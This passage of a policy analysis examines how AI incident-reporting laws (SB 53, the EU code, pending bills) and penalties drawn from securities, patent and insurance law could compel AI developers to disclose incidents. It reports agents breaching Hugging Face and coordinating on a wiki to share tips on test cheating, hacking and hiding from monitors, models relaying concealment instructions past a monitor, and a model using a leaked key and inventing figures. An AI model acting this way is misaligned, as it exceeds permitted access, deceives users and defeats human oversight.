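OpenAI went public about a day after making the connection, although no American law required it to. It had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face was already investigating and had records of the attack, so the connection would probably have been discovered anyway.

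*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI still faced legal risk. The Next Web wrote in September that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the hack and that 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. An attorney general can use other laws, or ask whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. But if OpenAI had said nothing about the break-in, California could not have penalized that silence under SB 53.

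### The wiki incident

In the second case, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming, as a message board for about two months earlier in the year. The victim was not a company with a security team. Anyone could edit the wiki, but it had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), though other outlets' counts range from 15,000 to 18,000.

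*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents traded tips on cheating in tests, hacking, and hiding their behavior from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on September 4. The posts had stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, so the researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) summarizes reporting that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured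 them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. It said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and had already shared similar cases. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach through its procedure for security incidents, whereas the wiki, in The Next Web's summary, had looked to the company like a research finding. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior and that it was "past time for us to define standards".

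The distinction makes sense if the purpose of reporting is to help victims, since nobody needed to change a password because of the wiki, though its moderators did have to clean it up. It makes less sense if the purpose is for officials to learn how frontier models behave. Someone who knew about the wiki in August would have known that agents had organized themselves more than once, and on someone else's website. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

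The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when, so the report may have arrived before or after the press coverage. OpenAI's filing doesn't show that the code required a report, since a cautious company might file one in a doubtful case. Receiving the report also doesn't mean that the Commission opened an investigation.

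The table applies each rule to the two cases. For Hugging Face, the dates run from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection.

| Rule | Main deadline | What starts it | Hugging Face | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably not reportable |
| EU code (voluntary) | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Probably reportable by July 25 | No clear category |
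| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Reportable by July 23 | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Knowing or reasonably believing | Reportable by July 27 | Probably reportable as evading oversight |

The European entry for Hugging Face is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

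OpenAI's public announcement would have met every deadline in the Hugging Face column. In the wiki case, the definition of what must be reported mattered far more than the deadline. SB 53 probably didn't cover the event, so a 24-hour limit in the law would have made no difference.

The two cases are not unusual in this respect. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026 and concluded that nearly all appear to fall outside SB 53, though they leave the legal question to a separate analysis. Their sample includes only disclosed incidents, so it can't show how many others the law doesn't cover.

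### What developers choose to disclose

On August 21, two weeks before the wiki became public, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to it.

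OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and, because of the word "could", might also cover some failed attempts. It would not cover the wiki, where the agents posted without bypassing security controls and took nothing confidential. If a legislature adopted this wording, its rule would cover a repeat of the last known incident but miss a new kind of incident that did not involve both.

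On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such behavior. It also released six reports on cases from the previous six months. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes models hiding mistakes and making up data. In one case, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used the summaries that carry information between stages of a long task to pass on instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor that checked 20% of training samples caught this six weeks later. In another case, a model that couldn't find some county earnings figures tried a leaked access key, then gave nine invented values and said it had read them off a chart.

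The voluntary framework has already given the public these reports, and SB 53 probably would not have required any of them. But relying on it lets the company decide what to include. OpenAI warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the organization operating an agent also controls the records, the labels and the timing of disclosure.

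Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover such events, whichever company is responsible. The formula supports this. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose some trust, but it faces no penalty for concealment, so the promise is weakest when the news is bad and reporting it would hurt the company most. A voluntary framework also doesn't bind competitors that never adopt one.

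Even when reporting is mandatory, the developer first decides whether an event qualifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company investigates potential incidents and then analyzes whether they meet the legal criteria for external reporting. Officials see only the incidents that the company judges to meet those criteria. European privacy law partly addresses the same problem by requiring companies to record every breach of personal data, including those they decide not to report, so that the regulator can check their decisions later. An AI law could require a similar log so that auditors could review developers' decisions not to report.

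### A fixed list or a general test

Facts like the wiki incident are hard to list in advance. Securities law addresses this problem with the concept of materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before a vote, omitted facts about how much influence a buyer already had over the company. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

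The lower court had used a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder *might* consider important. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected it partly because managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

A similar rule for AI could require developers to report any fact that would significantly change a reasonable official's view of the risks from their models. The wiki incident would probably have qualified, at least after the Hugging Face breach. A dangerous capability that no list mentions might also qualify.

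A general test can also catch facts that fall below a numerical cutoff. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because reasonable investors, like doctors and regulators, act on weaker evidence. An AI developer with four dangerous results in twenty trials could make the same argument, and a materiality test would give officials grounds to reject it.

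The drawback of a general test is uncertainty. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether the wiki was material in June, before anyone knew about Hugging Face, and a judge who knows what happened later may find the answer more obvious than it was at the time. Courts are also reluctant to impose very large fines for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear. Violations are easier to prove when the rule lists specific events, so the heaviest penalties should be for failing to report those events, and a general test with smaller penalties can cover the rest. Another compromise, used in the AI Incident Reporting Act, is to let the Secretary of Commerce add new kinds of incident through regulations. Developers would get advance notice of each addition, but they still would not have to report the first event of a new kind.

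The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie*, the case about the sulfur limit, that a company can lawfully leave even a material fact unmentioned. Macquarie's shares had fallen 41% when it revealed that customers were renting less of its storage. Investors argued that it had broken a federal rule requiring public companies to discuss known trends that might affect their business. The Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a breach of such a rule unless the omission made a statement misleading.

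Investors therefore can't use that rule to make up for a gap in an AI law. A developer that declines to answer a question from Congress, as Ryan says OpenAI did, has made no statement that could mislead anyone. A separate, stricter law makes companies that sell newly registered shares liable for leaving required material facts out of the registration statement.

### Starting the clock

A short deadline does little to speed disclosure if the company controls when the clock starts. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave public companies four business days to disclose a material cyberattack, counted from when the company decided that the attack was material. The rule required companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but that still left them plenty of room to put off the decision. The FRONTIER Act's clock would start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable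 belief, so putting off a decision would not extend the deadline.

That wording leaves open whose knowledge counts. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, about seven weeks before the leaders who handled the July response understood their significance. If any employee's knowledge is enough, a company could miss a deadline because its managers didn't know there was anything to report. If only executives' knowledge counts, managers have a reason not to ask. A sensible compromise would count the knowledge of anyone responsible for training, testing or security, and require a channel for passing it on. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September.

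Drug regulation sets a more concrete threshold for reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a company to have four pieces of information before it files a report on an injury: an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The company does not have to establish first that the drug caused the injury. For AI, the equivalent could be a known model, an account of what it did, the system it affected and a log or witness.

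The right reporting deadline depends on what the recipient can do with the report. The agents at Hugging Face went from finding credentials to controlling clusters of servers in about two days. A report after 15 days can inform policy, but is too late to warn other companies the same agents might be attacking. SB 53's 24-hour rule wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require faster reports for any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

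Early reports are incomplete and sometimes wrong. OpenAI took until August 26, more than five weeks after making the connection, to publish its full technical report. A rule can therefore require the basic facts first and the explanation later. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow supplemental reports, and signatories of the European code send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. A developer should also be able to correct an honest mistake in its first report without penalty, or its lawyers will delay the report until every sentence is legally safe.

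### Too few reports or too many

A broader definition brings in more of the important facts and many more unimportant ones. Suppose 20 important things happen at AI companies in a year and an agency has the staff to investigate 50 reports. Under a narrow rule, it receives 40 reports, including 8 of the important ones, and investigates them all. Under a broad rule, it receives 1,000 reports, including all 20 important ones. If it can't tell which reports are important and picks 50 at random, it will find one important case on average. The broad rule helps only if the agency can pick out important reports at more than eight times the rate of random selection.

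Large penalties for concealment encourage over-reporting when the definition of a reportable fact is vague. With a fine of $210 million and a detection probability of 0.2, a company that doesn't report an event with only a 1% chance of being reportable faces an expected penalty of $420,000. If a confidential report costs $50,000 in staff time, the company will file it. The economist Előd Takáts described this effect in a 2011 model of banks that must report suspected money laundering. When the fine for failing to report is too high, banks report almost everyone, and investigators can no longer tell which customers the banks really suspect. He concluded that lower fines could produce better information.

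Drug companies have had a similar problem. FDA staff reviewed a sample of urgent safety reports from cancer drug trials in 2015 and judged only about one in seven to be informative.

There are few frontier developers, but each runs an enormous number of agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as saying in September that reviewing its "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months and that it was notifying dozens of third parties. If every attempt by an agent to cheat on a test were reportable, the Commerce Department would receive more reports than its staff could read. So far, though, the evidence suggests that reporting requirements are too narrow. The best-known incidents of 2026 fell outside the only American disclosure law in force, and widening it to cover a few dozen serious events a year would not overwhelm anyone.

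Regulators can widen the definition of what must be reported without requiring every report immediately, as the FDA does for drugs already on the market. A company must report an adverse event within 15 days if it is both serious, such as a death, hospitalization or lasting disability, and unexpected, meaning that the drug's label doesn't mention it. Liver failure that isn't mentioned on the label must be reported within 15 days, while a headache that is listed there can wait for a periodic report. Companies have not always complied, but sorting events by whether they are serious and unexpected is a sound approach.

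For AI, the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new model could serve as the label. A serious event, including a near miss, would need a prompt report if it involved behavior that the transparency report had not described. For example, the first time agents used a stranger's website to coordinate and hide from monitors, the developer would have to tell officials within days. Once the developer had described the behavior publicly, minor repetitions could go into the quarterly summary. An event that caused harm would need a prompt report even if the developer had already described the behavior.

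Developers would then have a reason to fill their transparency reports with vague warnings, so that nothing counted as unexpected. Under the FDA's definition, an event is still unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label's description, so a warning about raised liver enzymes doesn't cover liver failure. By the same standard, a warning that a model "may behave in unintended ways" would not excuse a developer from reporting that its agents had taken over a wiki.

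## Using forfeiture: losing the whole right for one omission

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer that concealed its agents' takeover of a wiki would face a fine. American patent law can be much harsher. Suppose a drug company holds a patent with twenty claims, the numbered sentences that define what competitors may not copy. When it applied for the patent, it hid an old article that would have defeated claim 3. If a judge finds that the company meant to deceive the patent office, the company can't enforce any of the twenty claims.

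### The duty of candor

A patent examiner hears only from the applicant, who often knows the field better. The federal rule on candor, 37 CFR 1.56, therefore requires inventors, their lawyers and anyone else substantively involved in an application to tell the patent office everything they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent (eCFR, *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*). Most of this is prior art, meaning earlier patents, articles and products that may show the invention isn't new. A fact is material if it would defeat a claim on its face or contradicts an argument the applicant is making. Applicants don't have to repeat what the office already has.

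Competitors do most of the enforcement. When a patent owner sues a company for infringement, the company can demand the owner's internal documents, question its staff under oath and argue that the owner got the patent by deception. Lawyers call this defense inequitable conduct. If the defendant proves it, the patent becomes unenforceable against everyone. Related patents can become unenforceable too, and the owner may have to pay the defendant's legal fees or face an antitrust claim for triple damages.

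The defense grew out of elaborate frauds. In *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944), a company's lawyers wrote an article praising its invention, persuaded a well-known expert to sign it, and used it to win over a hostile patent office. The company later paid the expert $8,000. The Supreme Court threw out the judgment the company had won with the patent. In *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), the Federal Circuit, which hears all patent appeals, recounts how lower courts then extended the defense to simple silence and raised the penalty from dismissal of the lawsuit to loss of the patent.

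### Routine accusations and buried examiners

In the 1980s the Federal Circuit made the defense easier to prove. It sometimes accepted negligence as evidence of intent, and it let strong evidence that a fact was important make up for weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it. Defendants also had reasons to accuse a patent owner even when they expected the accusation to fail. Johnson (2017), in *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense*, explains that the charge can add thousands of documents and several witnesses to a case. It also makes the owner look dishonest to the jury. These pressures may lead the owner to settle for less.

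The Federal Circuit cited an estimate that 80% of patent infringement cases included a charge of inequitable conduct. Rantanen (2013), in *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, traced the figure to a 1988 position paper that contained no data. A later study reported a rise from 4% of cases in 2000 to 40% in 2008, but it counted documents in a database that was growing fast. Rantanen noted that documents containing the word "chicken" increased more than fivefold over the same years. Rantanen counted cases instead and found that, among those in which the defendant had filed an answer, 26% included the charge in 2000 and 41% in 2008. Some of these were token mentions in a list of defenses.

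Courts seldom agreed with the accusers. From 1983 to 2010, the Federal Circuit concluded that an applicant had committed inequitable conduct about 2.5 times a year.

Applicants were frightened anyway, and many responded by submitting everything they could find. The US government told the court in *Therasense* about an applicant who submitted 900 references without saying which ones mattered. Applicants also avoided explaining their references, because a future opponent could attack any explanation as misleading. An examiner with limited time may be as unlikely to find one important article among 900 as one the applicant left out.

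In *Do applicant patent citations matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013) looked at how examiners had handled more than a thousand applications. When examiners rejected claims, they relied almost entirely on prior art they had found themselves rather than art the applicant had submitted. One possible reason is overload. Another is that applicants can word their claims to avoid the prior art they know about, so the art they submit is less likely to defeat those claims.

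Robert Budens, president of the examiners' union, objected in Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study* that the researchers should have asked whether the examiners' own references were at least as good as the applicants'. If they were, examiners did nothing wrong by preferring them, but the large effort applicants put into disclosure still achieved little.

### The Therasense decision

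The *Therasense* case concerned a strip for measuring blood sugar. For thirteen years U.S. examiners had refused Abbott's application, often because of an older Abbott patent that described a strip with a protective membrane, to be used "optionally, but preferably" on live blood. In 1997 Abbott argued that specialists would have understood the membrane to be necessary for whole blood, so a strip without one was new. Its research director swore to this, and the U.S. patent office granted the patent. Abbott did not mention that its European lawyers had told the European Patent Office that the same sentence was "unequivocally clear" and that the membrane was optional.

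A trial judge held the patent unenforceable. The full Federal Circuit set stricter tests and sent the case back. A defendant must now show by clear and convincing evidence that the applicant knew about the fact, knew it was material and deliberately withheld it. Carelessness is not enough, and the defense fails if the evidence supports an equally reasonable innocent explanation. The defendant must also show that the patent office would have refused at least one claim if it had known the fact, a test called but-for materiality.

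The court made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false sworn statement. A defendant who proves such misconduct need not show that it affected the outcome. Failing to mention prior art does not qualify. Like securities law, patent law therefore treats false statements more harshly than omissions.

These tests are strict, but they can be met. In 2012 the same trial judge applied them to Abbott's patent and again held it unenforceable.

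The judges' reasoning in *Therasense v. Becton* is a warning to anyone drafting a forfeiture rule. The majority argued that because the penalty destroys an entire patent, courts should generally impose it only when the applicant used deception to win a claim it didn't deserve. This narrowed the offense but left the penalty as severe as before. Judge Kathleen O'Malley, writing separately, would have changed the penalty instead, letting judges cancel only some claims, dismiss only the lawsuit before them, or choose another remedy "commensurate with the violation".

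Judge William Bryson and three colleagues dissented from the but-for test. Bryson described an applicant who knows that someone else used the invention earlier but doesn't disclose it. The applicant keeps a valuable patent if nobody finds out, and otherwise loses only a patent it should never have had. The concealment penalty F in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero. The patent office can't easily supply the missing penalty, because it lacks investigators and seldom learns of misconduct within the five years it has to bring charges.

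Bryson's argument is weaker when the hidden fact affects only part of a patent. The drug company that hid an article about claim 3 puts nineteen good claims at risk. But if the article would have defeated all twenty claims, the company has little to lose by hiding it and is most tempted to do so.

A but-for test would be even less suitable for AI. The test depends on whether an official would have decided differently, but under SB 53 no official decides whether a developer may launch a model. A developer could therefore argue that nothing it concealed would have changed any decision.

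The duty of candor still requires applicants to disclose some facts that they can now conceal without losing the patent. The USPTO's *Revision of the Duty To Disclose Information in Patent Applications* (2016) proposed changes to the disclosure rule after *Therasense*, but the current text keeps the older definition of materiality.

### Accusations and findings after 2011

Rantanen found that the share of cases with a charge of inequitable conduct fell from 41% in 2008 to 35% in 2010 and 21% in 2012. The fall began before *Therasense*, though most of it came in 2011 and 2012. In *Exergen v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Federal Circuit began requiring defendants to state in detail who withheld what, when and how, which may have removed the token accusations. Rantanen warns that the trend could have other causes or be random variation. Congress also changed the mix of cases in 2011, when it stopped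 patent owners from suing many unrelated companies in a single lawsuit.

Johnson cites a figure for early 2015 that was still about 20%. Owners were filing more lawsuits by then, so the total number of accusations may not have fallen much.

There is less evidence about how often the defense succeeds. Swanson argues in *The Exergen and Therasense effects* that the 2011 decision was probably unnecessary and made deception too hard to prove. According to Johnson, Swanson's figures suggest that the defense succeeded about 9% of the time when courts ruled on it in the latest year studied. But Johnson reports that other researchers found a calculation error in Swanson's work, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

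Defendants still win some of these cases. The law firm Klarquist lists Federal Circuit decisions from 2018, 2020 and 2021 that upheld findings of inequitable conduct. In the 2021 case, *Belcher v. Hospira*, a company officer told the patent office that a range was "critical" to its drug while withholding prior art that disclosed the same range. The judges did not believe his explanations. But in 2024, Amazon failed to defeat patents on voice processing. IP Update's *Freshub, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc* explains that Amazon had not shown that the patent applicant's lawyer meant to deceive the office.

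Even before *Therasense*, intent was the main obstacle to proving inequitable conduct. *The Federal Circuit and Inequitable Conduct* (Petherbridge, Rantanen and Mojibi, 2011) found that the court was strict mostly in requiring proof of intent, and less in its test of materiality. A forfeiture rule for AI developers would probably lead to similar trials, with lawyers arguing over internal messages and what a safety manager understood and when. That would give companies a reason to write less down.

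None of these studies shows whether applicants now submit fewer useless references. Johnson expects the practice to continue because courts could loosen the tests again during a patent's life. Johnson would abolish the defense and enforce the duty with fines or professional discipline.

### Curing an omission

In 2011 Congress also gave owners a way to repair a patent. In a supplemental examination, the owner gives the patent office information it had left out or corrects information it got wrong. If this raises a substantial new question about the patent, the office re-examines it and may narrow or cancel claims. Courts then can't use the original omission to hold the surviving claims unenforceable. If the drug company confessed, it might lose claim 3 but would keep the other nineteen.

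To be protected, the owner must complete the procedure, including any re-examination, before suing. The procedure doesn't protect against a detailed accusation that someone has already made in court. If the office learns that the owner may have committed a material fraud, it must refer the matter to the US attorney general.

Johnson thinks the deadline makes the procedure too weak to stop applicants from overloading examiners. The procedure may also be too generous to owners who plan ahead. A company that has a hundred patents and expects to sue over two of them could keep quiet about all hundred and later cure those two. Meanwhile, competitors might stay out of a market or pay for licenses because of patents the company didn't deserve. An AI law that borrowed this idea would need a deadline tied to the discovery of the fact, since a dangerous model can do harm long before anyone goes to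 court.

### Proportionate remedies in British insurance

British insurance law used to work much like American patent law. A customer had to volunteer every material fact, and an insurer that discovered an omission could cancel the whole policy and refuse every claim. Marsh's *New Regime of Proportionate Remedies* (2016) notes that an insurer could do this even if the omission was innocent and the missing fact would have raised the premium only slightly.

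Under the UK's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, in force since April 2013, consumers no longer have to guess what an insurer might want to know, but must take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts. Businesses must still volunteer material facts, but under the Insurance Act 2015, in force since August 2016, the penalty for an omission now depends on why they made it and what difference it made.

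The remedies for businesses are in a schedule to the 2015 Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*. If the omission was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can still cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. Otherwise the insurer gets roughly the position it would have had if it had known the truth. If it would have refused to insure the business at all, it can cancel but must return the premium. If it would have added a condition, such as requiring a burglar alarm, the policy applies as if it contained that condition. If it would have charged more, it can reduce each claim in proportion:

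Payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium due)

Suppose a bakery paid £10,000 for a policy that would have cost £15,000 if it had mentioned an earlier fire. It paid two-thirds of the correct premium, so it receives two-thirds of each claim. On a £90,000 claim it gets £60,000, whereas under the old rule it would have received nothing.

This reduction doesn't penalize concealment, because the bakery paid two-thirds of the price and got two-thirds of the cover. If the insurer discovers such omissions in only half of the claims it pays, businesses that leave out a fire receive five-sixths of the cover on average for two-thirds of the price. A dishonest owner would find that attractive, which is a good reason to keep cancellation for deliberate and reckless omissions. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* says the insurer has to prove that an omission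 was deliberate or reckless.

The 2015 Act also deals with the problem of the 900 references by requiring a business to present its information in a reasonably clear and accessible way. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2016) explains that this requirement is meant to discourage "data dumping" by customers and passive reading by insurers. An AI law could copy the requirement almost word for word. A developer that sent officials 40,000 pages of test logs without pointing out the four dangerous trials would then not have met its duty.

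The proportionate remedies would be harder to copy. If a developer had carelessly left a dangerous capability out of a report, officials could impose the conditions they would have set at the time, such as selling the model only to vetted customers. An insurer can show what it would have done from its price lists and its decisions on similar businesses, but officials who oversee frontier models have few past decisions to point to, so a developer could easily dispute their account.

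### A $5 billion license

Suppose the $50 billion developer from the earlier example needs a license to sell its new model, and the license is worth $5 billion to it. As before, reporting a dangerous capability would cost $42 million, and the probability of detection is 0.2. If the developer lost the license whenever officials discovered a concealed finding, silence would cost it 0.2 × $5 billion, or $1 billion on average, which is far more than the cost of reporting.

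If tribunals find forfeiture too harsh and impose it in only 2% of detected cases, the expected cost of silence falls to 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million. The developer then saves $22 million on average by hiding the finding. Tribunals would have to take the license in at least 4.2% of detected cases to make reporting as cheap as silence. A $210 million fine after every detection would deter the developer just as well.

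The 2% is an assumption. The patent record can't provide a real figure because nobody knows how many applicants deceived the office. But judges in patent cases narrowed an offense because its penalty was so large, and they might be even more reluctant to withdraw an AI model. Withdrawal would also hurt hospitals and businesses that relied on the model and had concealed nothing.

Rare forfeiture can still produce many trivial reports, just as large fines can. Hiding a minor event with a 1% chance of counting as material would cost the developer $200,000 on average, more than the $50,000 it might spend on a report. The developer therefore reports the minor event but still hides the dangerous capability. Patent applicants probably behaved in a similar way. Adding another reference cost almost nothing, so even a small risk of losing the patent was enough to make them add it, but disclosing the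 one article that would defeat the patent was much more expensive.

The expected loss may understate how much people fear forfeiture. With these numbers, a developer that stays silent has a 0.4% chance of losing a $5 billion license. That is an expected loss of $20 million, but cautious directors might pay more than that to avoid the risk. Patent lawyers, whose reputations were at stake, took small risks seriously. A startup that expects to fail without a quick launch may care much less.

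Smaller forfeitures may deter better because tribunals are more willing to use them. If a temporary suspension cost the developer $400 million, imposing it in 53% of detected cases would be enough to deter concealment. This applies O'Malley's idea to AI. In *Inequitable Conduct*, McGowan makes a related criticism of patent law, arguing that standards that treat dissimilar patent owners alike serve disclosure badly.

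### The second concealed fact

All-or-nothing forfeiture also gives a company that has already hidden one problem little reason to report the next, because hiding more adds nothing to the punishment. Economists say that such a penalty lacks marginal deterrence.

Suppose forfeiture always follows detection, and the developer has hidden one dangerous capability when it discovers another. If a single investigation would reveal both or neither, the expected loss is $1 billion whether it hides one or two. Reporting the second, however, would cost $42 million and might lead officials to the first.

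The result is less extreme if officials could discover each fact separately. If each of two secrets has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance that at least one comes out is 36%, so the expected loss rises from $1 billion to $1.8 billion. That increase is still a strong reason to report the new finding, provided that the report doesn't expose the old one. But if forfeiture follows in only 2% of detected cases, the second secret adds $16 million to the expected loss, and hiding it is cheaper than reporting it.

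With a fine of $210 million for each concealed fact, every further concealment adds $42 million to a company's expected cost, even if one investigation would reveal them all. A forfeiture rule can have the same effect if it adds a fine or a longer suspension for each further omission. It must also let a company come forward after its first omission, which patent owners could not effectively do before 2011.

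### When forfeiture makes sense, and what a developer could lose

Forfeiture is easiest to defend when a company has deliberately deceived officials about a grave danger. Suppose a developer's managers know that a model gave dangerous help in four of twenty trials, but they delete those four logs and report no dangerous results. Officials depend on the developer for most of what they know about its models, and they can no longer trust its other reports. Taking away its right to sell punishes the deception and protects the public from further false reports.

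Such cases also tend to leave better evidence than simple silence does. In a recent dispute over childproof placemats, a patent owner falsely denied searching for prior art, and two of its witnesses repeatedly gave testimony contradicted by documents from the time. Crowell & Moring's *From the Highchair to the Courtroom* describes how the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that barred the owner from relief. As in the older Supreme Court cases, the penalty was for the owner's conduct in the lawsuit.

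Forfeiture can also deter companies that fines don't. A startup with $200 million in the bank can't pay a $1 billion fine, but it can lose a license worth $5 billion. A rich company may treat a fine as a cost of launching early, and its investors may be happy to pay, but they can't buy back a right that the state refuses to return. Forfeiture doesn't always work when the necessary fine is too large to collect, though. If reporting would cost the company $4.2 billion and the detection probability is 0.05, a rule that always takes the $5 billion license from a company caught concealing costs it only $250 million on average, so it still does better by staying silent.

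No American law licenses frontier models, so lawmakers would have to create a right that developers would not want to lose. A license would be the most powerful option, but it would require officials to decide which models may go on sale, a much larger job than collecting reports.

A liability shield would require less work from officials. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, the RISE Act, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they published documentation of the products' limits and known failures and kept it up to date. A developer that concealed a material failure could lose that protection. Injured people would then have a reason to look for concealment, as companies accused of infringing a patent do now. They would also have a reason to allege it in every case, so the law should require detailed accusations from the start, as the *Exergen*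 decision did for patents. The shield would do little to make developers report near misses, because no one is injured in a near miss and so no one would sue.

Public contracts already work this way to some extent. Federal agencies can bar a contractor, usually for up to three years, if its managers knowingly fail to report credible evidence of certain crimes connected with a government contract. Congress could extend this rule to developers that conceal dangerous capabilities or critical safety incidents. If the $50 billion developer stood to lose $500 million in profit from government work, agencies would need to bar it in 42% of detected cases for reporting to cost it no more than silence. Agencies that relied on its models might hesitate to bar it, and the threat would not deter a developer with no government customers.

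## Setting fines in proportion to harm, revenue or delay

Every American law on frontier AI relies on fines instead of forfeiture. Lawmakers who want to fine AI developers for concealment can base the amount on the harm, the company's gain, its revenue, the length of the delay or how blameworthy its managers were. Each basis gives the company a different reason to report and a different way to shrink the fine. Traffic fines involve a similar choice. Finland ties its larger ones to the driver's income, so a Finnish businessman had to pay €121,000 for speeding in 2023. Another country might have based his fine on how far he exceeded the limit, or on the damage if he had hit something.

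### What each basis rewards

A fine that rises with the harm gives a company a reason to limit the damage, and most people would consider it fair. For concealment, the relevant harm is only what happened because officials and victims didn't know. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that its agents have stolen passwords and keeps quiet, and on Friday the agents use one to break into a hospital's network. The concealment penalty should reflect Friday's break-in, which a prompt warning might have prevented. The developer will argue that the hospital would have ignored the warning. It can also hide the extent of the damage by settling privately with the hospital in return for silence. If the agents never use the passwords, a fine based on harm is zero.

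To base a fine on gain, officials estimate what the company saved by keeping quiet (D in the formula). The US Environmental Protection Agency does this with polluters. It calculates what a factory saved by installing a filter late and tries to recover at least that much. The gain from avoiding a launch delay is harder to estimate because a delay has no set price, as a filter does. A developer could claim that it would have fixed the model in two days and launched on time, and its own schedules would be the main evidence. A fine equal to the gain is also too small to deter concealment when most of it goes undetected. Federal judges can fine a convicted company up to twice its gain, which cancels the expected gain from concealment only if the probability of detection is at least 0.5. At 0.2, the fine has to be five times the gain.

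Revenue is much easier to look up, and a fine based on it hurts a large company about as much as a small one. But revenue has little to do with the concealed fact. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing would owe nothing. A fast-growing company also benefits if the law uses last year's accounts. If its sales have tripled since then, a maximum fine of 3% is only 1% of current sales. A corporate group may try to put its models in a subsidiary with few sales, so the law should count the whole group's revenue.

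California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used in training, which can be calculated even for a laboratory without sales. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million. But a developer could try to book part of the training cost as general research, and a company that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would face a smaller fine.

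A daily fine gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report sooner. It also helps the government penalize concealment that began years ago. The federal government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, and the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the period starts when the violation occurs, even if nobody could have known about it. If each day of silence is a separate violation, a company that hid an incident for six years should still owe for the last five. A company could try to end the daily fines by filing a vague report, so the fine should keep growing until the report contains the required facts. Daily fines are also smallest when officials discover the concealment quickly, and a company that hides a finding only to get through a launch might owe for just a few weeks.

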